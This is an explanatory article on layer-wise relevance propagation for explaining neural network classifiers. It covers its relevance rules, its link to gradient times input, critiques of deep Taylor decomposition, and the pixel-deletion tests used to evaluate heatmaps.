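# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the deletion tests used to check it

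## What is a relevance score, and why does it need a test?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single outputs of a neural network. It takes one output, such as the score a network gives to the label "cat" for a photograph, and divides it among the inputs. Each pixel's share is its relevance score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They also ran a first check on it by altering the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the output fell. Checks of this kind are called deletion tests.

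### Classifiers and heatmaps

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) and returns one number for each class it can assign. For a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, x holds 784 brightness values, and the classifier returns ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat such an output as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The classifier assigns the class with the largest output. An explanation deals with one output at a time, usually written f(x).

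A neural network is a classifier that consists of many small units arranged in layers. A unit receives numbers from the units of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function σ. The result is the unit's activation:

aₖ = σ(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below, and wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from j to k. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If a unit receives inputs of 0.5 and 2, with weights 4 and −1 and a bias of 1, the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the activation is also 1. If the second input rises from 2 to 4, the sum drops to −1 and the activation to 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly match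 the labels.

One of the digit networks that Bach and colleagues trained has 784 input pixels, two layers of 400 units each, and ten outputs. Its roughly 478,000 weights are too many to read. The network is also hard to interpret because the function σ makes the effect of one pixel depend on the values of the others. Without σ, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and anybody could see what each pixel added to it.

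A heatmap is meant to show which parts of one input made such a network give its output. It colours each pixel by its relevance score, often red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. It doesn't show which features matter for a class on average. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a bicycle, whose typical features may be the wheels and the handlebar. If something in a photograph hides both, a classifier can still correctly output "bicycle", perhaps because of a cyclist in the picture, but a list of typical features won't explain how.

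### Two meanings of importance

The word "important" has two readings here, and they can put the same inputs in opposite order.

Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how much the output would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. The score is usually the absolute value or square of the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. LRP is a decomposition method, which scores an input by how much of the present output it accounts for. These scores have to add up to f(x), at least approximately. A positive score means that the input supports the class, and a negative score means that it counts against the class.

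The difference is easiest to see in a model with two inputs and no σ, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Raising x₁ changes f by w₁ times the increase, wherever x₁ started. Sensitivity analysis therefore returns the weights, w₁ and w₂ (or their sizes, if it drops the sign). Decomposition returns the terms w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which add up to f.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The weights show where to put the next dollar, and they favour the second investment by almost ten to one. But if the first investment is $100,000 and the second is $1,000, the first produces $105,000 of the $115,000 total and the second produces $10,000. Ranking the investments by how much of the total they produce therefore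 reverses the order given by the weights.

An input's contribution and its gradient can also have opposite signs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives a linear example in which the inputs 1 and −1 produce an output of 2. Each input contributes +1, which is its weight times its value (1 × 1 for the first and −1 × −1 for the second). Raising the second input would lower the output, even though its current contribution is positive.

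An input of zero contributes nothing under the product rule, however large its weight. This matters for images because the experimenter chooses which number represents the blank background. In some of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues set white pixels to −1 and black pixels to 1 so that the network could use both as evidence.

For photographs, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the contrast as two questions. Sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" and decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?" Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a rooster standing partly behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity heatmap would mark the flowers, since changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and probably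 raise the score. A decomposition marks the red comb and the wattle. Flowers are no evidence of a rooster, so the sensitivity map looks wrong to anyone who wanted the second question answered. (Both papers come from the circle that developed LRP, which had a reason to prefer that question. The distinction itself is sound.)

Sensitivity is useful in its own right. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes experiments on weather models that use the signed derivatives to choose what to change. For example, one can strengthen a low-pressure system that the derivatives mark as influential and check whether the predicted wind speeds rise, as physics says they should. But a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of derivatives. When Samek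 and colleagues fed a large image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the derivatives of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself.

The terms "local" and "global" have opposite meanings in different papers. Ancona and colleagues call the weight w a local explanation and the product wx a global one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these labels.

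The obvious way to turn sensitivity into a decomposition for a real network is to multiply each derivative by its input, as in the linear case. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up to the output in ReLU networks without biases, because doubling every input of such a network doubles its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is therefore slightly too strict in stating that they add up only when f is linear. For example, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) has derivatives 1 and −1 at the point (3, 1), so the products are 3 and −1, which sum to the output, 2. If a bias of 1 is added inside the bracket, the output becomes 3 but the products still sum to 2.

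Multiplying the derivative by the input works worse where the function is flat. Let f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the product is also zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. LRP instead divides the output among the inputs by working back through the network layer by layer.

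### Why there is no answer key

Relevance scores can add up to the classifier's output and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule for a linear classifier that satisfies their own sum requirement exactly but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could ever count as evidence against the decision. There are infinitely many ways to split an output among 784 pixels, so we need something besides the sum to tell a good split from a bad one.

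A classifier's decisions are easy to check against the labels people have given the pictures, but there are no such labels for relevance. Samek and colleagues observe that to write down the correct heatmap, an expert would have to understand how the network decides, and would then have little need for the heatmap. An odd heatmap is also ambiguous. In their experiments with an older type of image classifier, Bach and colleagues found that blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane". A fault in the explanation method could produce such a heatmap, but so could a classifier that had learned to associate sky with aeroplanes because they are often photographed in the air.

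Picking the heatmap that makes the most sense is a poor substitute for a test. Ancona and colleagues object that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, which penalises any method that reflects the network more closely. A heatmap is plausible if it looks sensible to a person and faithful if it reflects what the model used. If a network recognises aeroplanes by the sky around them, a heatmap that colours only the aeroplane is plausible but unfaithful. The worse the network, the more a faithful heatmap ought to look like nonsense. Samek and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper that a random classifier will yield random heatmaps. Likewise, a classifier trained on no pictures of 3s cannot treat a missing stroke as the mark of a 3.

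A less subjective standard would use the outline of the object, rewarding heatmaps that put their positive scores on the pixels belonging to the cat. Bach and his co-authors considered this for handwritten digits and rejected it because of cases like the 3 and the 8. The two digits share the horizontal stroke in the middle but differ on the left-hand side, where an 8 closes its loops and a 3 is blank. LRP gave those blank pixels positive scores for the class "3" and negative scores for the class "8", much as a person might reason. An outline standard would count every one of those positive scores as an error. It would also give a perfect score to a heatmap that coloured the whole digit evenly, even though such a heatmap would be useless for telling a 3 from an 8 or a 9. In photographs, the surroundings, such as the sky, can also be real evidence, which an outline standard would count as error.

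### Deleting inputs in order

A deletion test checks relevance scores by altering inputs and measuring how the network's output changes. Destroying an input should lower the output if that input mattered, and change it little otherwise. The tester sorts the inputs by relevance score, alters them one after another (by setting pixels to zero or to random values, for example), runs the network again after each step and plots the output. In the order "most relevant first", or MoRF, the tester starts with the highest-scoring inputs. Testers take a steep drop in the curve as a sign that the heatmap gave high scores to inputs the network depended on, and a flat curve as a sign that it missed them. In the order "least relevant first", or LeRF, the curve of a good heatmap stays flat for a long time and falls only near the end, when the tester alters the highest-scoring inputs. Samek and colleagues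 defined both orders in 2015. Other papers report "deletion" and "insertion" scores, which *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) describes as conversions of the same two measurements.

The deletion test needs no labels and no human judge. It uses only the order of the scores, so two heatmaps that rank the pixels the same way get the same curve, even if their scores differ in size or don't add up to f(x).

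A test that deletes inputs by setting them to zero is much closer to measuring contribution than sensitivity. In the investment model, deleting inputs in order of contribution takes the predicted capital from $115,000 to $10,000 and then to zero, while deleting them in order of weight takes it from $115,000 to $105,000 and then to zero. Decomposition gets the steeper curve here as a matter of arithmetic, but sensitivity analysis isn't meant to measure contributions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of explanation separately for a related reason, that they capture subtly different aspects of the model. Samek and colleagues concede in the 2015 paper that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem", though they still rank it against LRP.

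In a linear model, the contributions predict the effect of every deletion exactly, but in a network they can't. Consider f = max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Scores of ½ and ½ correctly predict the drop of 1 when both inputs are deleted, but wrongly predict a drop of ½ when only one is. Scores of 0 and 0 correctly predict no change when one input is deleted, but miss the drop when both are. Ancona and colleagues generalize this by proving that, for a family of methods that includes one form of LRP, the scores match the effect of deleting every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

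Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a picture of a handwritten 0. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. The other method, which scores each pixel by how much the output falls when that pixel alone is set to zero, did not. The Integrated Gradients heatmap looks better by eye, because it is less scattered and an empty middle is a good reason to call something a zero. When they deleted pixels in the order of the scores, the output changed faster at first with the second method, but from about the twentieth pixel on, it had changed more with Integrated Gradients.

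## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

LRP first runs a forward pass through the network, which computes the activations and the output f(x) as usual. A backward pass then redistributes f(x) one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. Bach and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2015, listed constraints that a formula for the backward pass has to satisfy. They pointed out that different algorithms with different results could satisfy all the constraints.

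### Conservation and messages

The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, f(x), and the outputs for all other classes start with zero. Each unit k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it. The part that goes to unit j is the message mⱼₖ. A unit must give away exactly the relevance it has:

Σⱼ mⱼₖ = Rₖ

and its own relevance must be the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above:

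Rⱼ = Σₖ mⱼₖ

The messages between two layers therefore add up to the total relevance of the upper layer and also to that of the lower layer, so the two totals are equal. Repeating this down to the inputs gives Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x), the conservation requirement. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues compare conservation to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since all the relevance that flows into a unit flows out again.

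Conservation leaves a great deal open. The counterexample from the previous section, in which every input gets the same sign as the output, has this formula for a linear classifier f = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ:

Rᵢ = f(x) · |wᵢxᵢ| / Σₕ |wₕxₕ|

Suppose there is no bias and the two terms wᵢxᵢ are 6 and −2, so that f = 4. The rule gives the inputs scores of 3 and 1. These add up to 4 as required, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues prefer the alternative Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/V, where V is the number of inputs. It gives scores of 6 and −2, which also add up to 4.

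Bach and colleagues mention another constraint that could narrow the choice. If two inputs both contribute positively to a unit, the one that contributes more should get at least as large a message. The faulty rule also satisfies this constraint, because the constraint compares only inputs with positive contributions. They therefore use the forward pass to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

### Three rules for dividing relevance

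Let zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ be the contribution of unit j to unit k, and let zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ be the sum that unit k feeds into its function σ. The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

mⱼₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

A unit that supplied 40% of the sum gets 40% of the relevance. A unit whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum gets a message of the opposite sign, and the other units' shares then add up to more than 100%. The function σ doesn't appear in the rule because the forward pass has already used it to compute the activations, so the rule also applies to units whose σ has no derivative.

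The weak spot of LRP-0 is the division. If a unit's contributions are 10 and −9.9, then zₖ is 0.1, and the messages are 100 and −99 times the relevance that the unit had to give away. LRP-epsilon limits this by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

mⱼₖ = zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

where sign(0) counts as +1. With ε = 0.1, the factors in the example drop to 50 and −49.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance has vanished. Without a bias, the lost fraction is ε / (|zₖ| + ε), which is small for a unit with a large sum and close to 1 for a unit with a sum near zero. Bach and colleagues left out the stabiliser when they computed their digit heatmaps because of this leak, which they noticed particularly when they explained a digit's score for a class other than its own. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining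 Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, count it as a benefit that ε also mutes weak and noisy contributions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) objects that the value of ε is rather arbitrary and may itself add noise.

LRP-alpha-beta avoids the cancellation in a different way. It divides the relevance once among the positive contributions and once among the negative ones, then combines the results with fixed weights:

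mⱼₖ = (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼₖ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zₖ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions. The terms zⱼₖ⁻ and zₖ⁻ are defined the same way for negative contributions. Each denominator adds contributions of only one sign, so they cannot cancel out and inflate the scores. With α = 2 and β = 1, the contributions 10 and −9.9 get factors of 2 and −1.

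Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, and illustrated it with both parameters at ½. This setting has the same fault as their own counterexample, since the fraction zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻ is positive, so a contribution of −9.9 would get +½ of the relevance. Samek, Montavon and colleagues use a minus sign instead in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016). They recommend α = 2 and β = 1 because it gives sharp, "nice-looking" heatmaps and can still show evidence against the class. The other common setting, α = 1 and β = 0, ignores negative contributions.

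Without biases, LRP-0 is the same formula with α = zₖ⁺ / zₖ, calculated separately for each unit. For contributions of 10 and −9.9, this α is 100. Fixing α at 2 keeps the scores in bounds but discards information about how strong the negative contributions were. Contributions of 10 and −0.1 get the same factors, 2 and −1, as contributions of 10 and −9.9. If a unit has no negative contributions, the negative part of the formula also becomes 0/0. Counting that part as zero with α = 2 makes the unit pass on twice the relevance it received, so conservation fails.

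### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

For the input x = (1, 2), the first unit computes 2 − 1 = 1 and the second computes 1 + 2 = 3, so f = 2 + 3 = 5.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. Of that 5, h₁ contributed 2 and h₂ contributed 3, so h₁ gets a relevance of 2 and h₂ gets 3.

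LRP-0 divides h₁'s relevance of 2 between x₁ and x₂ in proportion to their contributions, 2 and −1, which sum to 1. This gives 2 · 2/1 = 4 to x₁ and 2 · (−1)/1 = −2 to x₂. Their contributions to h₂ are 1 and 2, so h₂ sends 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The relevance scores are 4 + 1 = 5 for x₁ and −2 + 2 = 0 for x₂.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule drops the negative contribution to h₁ and assigns all of h₁'s relevance of 2 to x₁. Nothing changes for h₂, which has no negative contributions. The scores are 2 + 1 = 3 for x₁ and 0 + 2 = 2 for x₂.

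A fourth rule, LRP-gamma, multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before it computes the proportions. At γ = 0 it is the same as LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the rule that keeps only positive contributions. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) treats this convergence as known.

| Rule in the hidden layer | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
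| LRP-0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

The stabiliser of 1 is far larger than anyone would use in practice, but it makes the loss of relevance easy to see. It removes half of the relevance that h₁ would otherwise pass back and only a quarter of what h₂ would, so the total shrinks and x₂ receives a larger share of it.

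LRP-0, LRP-gamma and the positive-only rule all conserve relevance but differ on whether x₂ mattered, so conservation can't show which is right. Deleting the inputs can't either, because the drops in output depend on the order of deletion. Setting x₁ to zero first switches h₁ off and leaves f = 2, a drop of 3, and setting x₂ to zero as well removes the remaining 2. These drops match the scores (3, 2). In the opposite order, setting x₂ to zero raises h₁ from 1 to 2 and lowers h₂ from 3 to 1, so the output stays at 5. Deleting x₁ then removes all 5, which matches the scores (5, 0). Both sets of scores also rank x₁ above x₂, so a deletion test would draw the same curve for both.

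### Biases and pooling

A unit's bias contributes to its output but doesn't come from any input, so each rule must specify where the bias's share of the relevance goes. In LRP-0 as Bach and colleagues write it, the denominator zₖ includes the bias bₖ, so the messages to the inputs add up to Rₖ(1 − bₖ/zₖ) and the bias receives the remaining Rₖbₖ/zₖ.

Suppose h₂ in the example had a bias of 1. Its activation would be 4 and the output 6. LRP-0 would still give the inputs scores of 5 and 0, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, the output would be 4 but the scores would still be 5 and 0, so the inputs' total relevance would exceed the output by 1. Exact conservation therefore holds for LRP-0 only in networks without biases, unless the bias's share is accounted for.

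Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share onto the unit's inputs. If the inputs split the share of the +1 bias equally, the scores become 5.5 and 0.5. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead leave the bias out of the denominator in their formula, so h₂ splits its relevance of 4 in the ratio 1 to 2, and the scores are 5.33 and 0.67. Both versions conserve relevance, and neither is obviously the correct one.

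Networks for photographs also contain pooling units, which summarise a small group of activations. A unit that adds up its group is an ordinary unit with weights of 1, so the rules apply unchanged. A max-pooling unit passes on only the largest activation in its group. Bach and colleagues treat the maximum as the limit of a generalised mean, in which each activation is raised to a power p before averaging. The matching rule gives unit j the share aⱼᵖ / Σₕ aₕᵖ of the pooling unit's relevance. For activations of 3 and 1, the larger one receives 75% at p = 1, 90% at p = 2, nearly 99% at p = 4, and all of it in the limit as p increases.

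Assigning all the relevance to the largest activation reproduces what the forward pass did, but it hides near-ties. An activation of 2.99 next to one of 3 gets no relevance, although the output would barely change if the larger one were removed. Layers that multiply activations by each other, such as the attention layers of language models, need different rules.

### LRP-0 is gradient times input

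In a network of ReLU units, LRP-0 turns out to be a familiar quantity in disguise. To see this, write the relevance of each unit as its activation times some factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. At the output this holds with a factor of 1, because the relevance there is f itself. Putting it into the rule gives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖcₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · cₖ

So the relevance in the layer below is again an activation times a factor, and the new factor is

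cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · cₖ

For a ReLU unit, the ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 if the sum zₖ is positive (the unit is then active) and 0 if it is negative, and these are also the values of the ReLU's derivative. That makes the formula for cⱼ the chain rule of calculus, by which one computes derivatives backwards through a network. Each factor cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ, and at the inputs

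Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the two-input network, both hidden units are active at (1, 2), so near that point f = 2(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) + x₁ + x₂ = 5x₁. The derivatives are 5 and 0, and multiplying each by its input gives the LRP-0 scores, also 5 and 0. The second input scores 0 because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel.

The derivation works only if the denominator includes the bias, because otherwise aₖ/zₖ wouldn't equal 1 in an active unit. Ancona and colleagues prove the equality under that condition for LRP-epsilon with a negligible ε, and credit earlier proofs from 2016. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* recommends using the equality to compute the scores as gradient times input, which involves no fractions and so needs no stabiliser.

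In ReLU networks, LRP-0 implicitly uses a derivative, the factor cᵢ, and a second point for comparison, an input of all zeros. Bach and colleagues had distinguished LRP from methods based on derivatives and listed it as an advantage that LRP needs neither a derivative nor a second point. They argued that a derivative at the point being explained has no direct relation to the function's value there.

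Multiplying the derivative by the input compares the input with zero. The 2021 paper *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* writes xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ as (xᵢ − 0) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, a slope times the distance from a baseline of zero. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues show that in ReLU networks without biases, the derivative is constant along the straight line from x to just short of the zero input, so the scores add up to the whole change in output along that line. In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2) raises the output from 0 to 5, and LRP-0 attributes the entire rise to x₁.

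LRP-0, like the product rule for linear models, gives an input of zero a score of zero, so the scores can depend on how the input is encoded. If we replace x₁ in the example with u₁ = x₁ − 1, we can adjust the biases of h₁ and h₂ so that the network's output stays the same for every case. In the case being explained, the input's value changes from 1 to 0, its LRP-0 score falls from 5 to 0, and the biases receive the entire 5. Sharing the biases' relevance equally among the inputs gives each 2.5. The zero input then gets a nonzero score, but the original scores aren't restored.

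Bach and colleagues used LRP-0 to explain their digit networks, with white pixels set to −1 and black pixels to 1. If the biases kept their shares, each pixel's LRP-0 score in the ReLU network was its value times the derivative used in sensitivity analysis. The vast majority of pixels were fully black or fully white, and on these the two methods could differ only in sign.

LRP-0 also fails in the same way as gradient times input on the flat function from the previous section, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, so working backwards layer by layer doesn't fix the problem by itself. The inactive ReLU unit contributes nothing, so all the relevance goes to the output bias and x gets zero.

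It does help with some other choices of σ. Ancona and colleagues show that for the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which levels off for large inputs, the ratio aₖ/zₖ is the average slope between 0 and zₖ. At zₖ = 3 the derivative is only about 0.01, while the average slope is about 0.33. LRP-0 therefore still passes relevance through a unit that has levelled off, where gradient times input would pass almost none. But the ratio causes problems for functions that aren't zero at zero. The sigmoid function is about ½ near zero, so at zₖ = 0.01 the ratio is about 50. In their experiments, LRP-epsilon failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with such units, and assigned most of the relevance to a few inputs.

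The equality also limits what LRP-0 can capture. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) groups LRP-epsilon and gradient times input with the methods that credit each input with only its own first-order effect and leave out effects that depend on several inputs at once. In the two-input network, LRP-0 captures only the effect x₂ has while x₁ is present.

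### Different rules at different depths

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout a network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the problems this causes in deep image classifiers. LRP-0 inherits the noise of the gradient, as in the barbell video, so its heatmaps are speckled. LRP-alpha-beta gives smooth heatmaps, but they hardly depend on the class being explained. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" mark mostly the same areas, because the rule tends to assign relevance to whichever features activate the network strongly.

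LRP-alpha-beta can also reverse signs near the output, where values may be negative. Suppose contributions of 1 and −6 produce an output of −5. With α = 1 and β = 0, the unit that contributed 1 receives all the relevance, −5, so the only evidence for the class is marked as evidence against it.

By 2019, researchers had gradually begun using different rules in different layers. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and end with fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from the whole layer below. The common combination uses LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers, where positive and negative evidence for the classes must be kept separate, and LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, where gradient noise would otherwise build up. At the input, it often uses a "flat" rule that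 divides a unit's relevance equally among all its input pixels, regardless of their values, so even pixels with a value of zero get relevance. Applying the flat rule to more of the lower layers makes the heatmap coarser, until it shows only a rough blob over the object. The 2021 review by Samek and colleagues suggests LRP-gamma for the lower convolutional layers.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to evaluate the recipe quantitatively. They ran one trained network on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and a deeper one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. People had drawn boxes around the objects in these pictures. For each image, they measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box of the object being explained, then averaged the shares. A heatmap that coloured every pixel equally would score 0.322 on Pascal VOC and 0.547 on ImageNet, because the boxes cover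 that much of the pictures.

| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet | ImageNet, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules (α = 2, flat at the input) | 0.532 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| LRP-alpha-beta throughout, α = 2 | 0.452 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
| LRP-alpha-beta throughout, α = 1 | 0.403 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The last column covers objects whose box fills at most a quarter of the picture. On ImageNet, the combined rules have their clearest lead over the single rules for these objects, but across all objects they barely beat LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2. The two single rules rank in the opposite order on ImageNet and Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to the deeper network used on ImageNet, which makes the gradient noisier, and to Pascal VOC pictures that contain several kinds of object,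 which lower the score of a rule that marks all of them.

In these results, combining the rules put more relevance on the object. Whether it also describes the network better depends on whether the network used the object, a concern that had also led Bach and colleagues to reject the outline standard for digits. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings with average colours. Covering the object lowered the output more sharply, especially for small objects, so it is reasonable on average to assume that the network used the object. But relevance outside the box may still be correct in a given picture, and a heatmap could score well by finding objects without following the network.

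Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, accept that the combined rules respond to the class being explained, but they think the improvement is shallower than it looks. Because the rules count only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, the fine pattern of the heatmap is practically fixed, and the relevance passed down from the fully connected layers can only brighten or darken parts of it. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 × 8 grid, the class can change the heatmap only at the level of those 64 blocks. This fits with earlier work by Sixt and others, in which some LRP heatmaps stayed the same after the last layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

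### Deep Taylor decomposition

With so many rules available, one would like a theory that says which to use. Montavon and other members of the group behind LRP offered one in 2017 under the name deep Taylor decomposition. It starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A reference point where f is zero is called a root point. If one is used, the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs. Bach and colleagues had already considered doing this for a whole network and found that good root points are hard to get. The nearest ones tend to look just like the original image, in which case a viewer learns nothing from the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ.

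Deep Taylor decomposition instead applies the Taylor expansion to one unit at a time. It assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. The relevance is then a ReLU function of the activations in the layer below, and one can look for a root point of this much simpler function. The terms of the expansion around that point become the messages sent to the layer below.

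The unit h₁ in the two-input network shows how this produces the rules. Its relevance is 2 · max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂), with slopes of 4 and −1, and the input is (1, 2). There are many points at which this relevance reaches zero:

- Shrinking both inputs together leads to the root point (0, 0). The differences from the input are 1 and 2, so the messages are 4 · 1 = 4 and −1 · 2 = −2. This is LRP-0.
- Shrinking only x₁, the input with a positive contribution, leads to (0.5, 2). The differences are 0.5 and 0, so the messages are 2 and 0. This is LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0.
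- Moving to the nearest root point leads to about (0.53, 2.12), with messages of about 1.88 and 0.12. This is a further rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

Choosing a rule therefore means choosing what to compare each unit's inputs with. Montavon and his co-authors recommended the positive-only rule for the hidden layers because its root points never require a negative activation, which a ReLU unit can't produce. The argument carries over from one layer to the next only if the factors cₖ stay roughly constant when the activations change. Samek and colleagues argued in their 2016 paper that they do, because each factor depends only weakly on any one activation, through two nested sums.

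Ancona and colleagues object to the resulting positive-only scores. The theory assumes that an input contains no evidence against the class, but in their experiments, covering some pixels raised the output.

Sixt and Landgraf criticize the derivation itself. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Within a region where the same units stay active, its slopes are constant and the expansion is exact, but across the border the slopes can be entirely different. A root point is therefore valid only if it lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge these regions, so the restriction that made root points hard to find for the whole network still applies.

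They then consider root points that do satisfy it. If the root point stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the scores reduce to the gradient times the difference between input and root point, which brings back the noisy gradient the theory was supposed to improve on. If the root point moves with the input, its movement affects the relevance of the layers below. The theory places no limit on that movement, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it could justify any explanation.

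Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the usual rules pick valid root points. They built a network with three layers of ten units and random weights, fed it 1,000 random inputs, and compared the slopes at each input with those at its root points, which should have been the same. None of the four rules they tried gave matching slopes at every root point, and for LRP-gamma with γ = 1 only 38.7% of the root points matched. The network was tiny and untrained, so the percentage is weak evidence about image classifiers in use. The test still refutes the claim that the rules follow from the theory in general, and Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

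The proofs seriously weaken deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP, but they are less of a problem for any particular rule. Each published rule fixes its root points in advance, so its heatmaps are not arbitrary. A rule may also describe a network well even if its derivation fails, but someone has to show that it does. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and others, which advises users to inspect the layers of their network and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Choosing rules this way makes heatmaps more plausible but doesn't show whether they are faithful to the network.

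## How were the scores first tested on images?

Bach and colleagues ran the first deletion tests of LRP on handwritten digits in 2015. Digits suit this test because nearly every pixel is black or white, so there is only one obvious way to alter it. Later that year, Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and used it to compare LRP with two other methods.

### Flipping the pixels of a digit

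The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1. Bach and colleagues flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1, which turned black into white and white into black.

The network had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU units each. During training, Bach and his co-authors shifted the digits by up to four pixels, so that the network would have to recognise shapes instead of positions. They also added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, so the network had already been trained on images with a few flipped pixels. After a million training steps, it labelled 99.2% of the digits correctly. Bach and his co-authors then used LRP-0 to compute the relevance scores.

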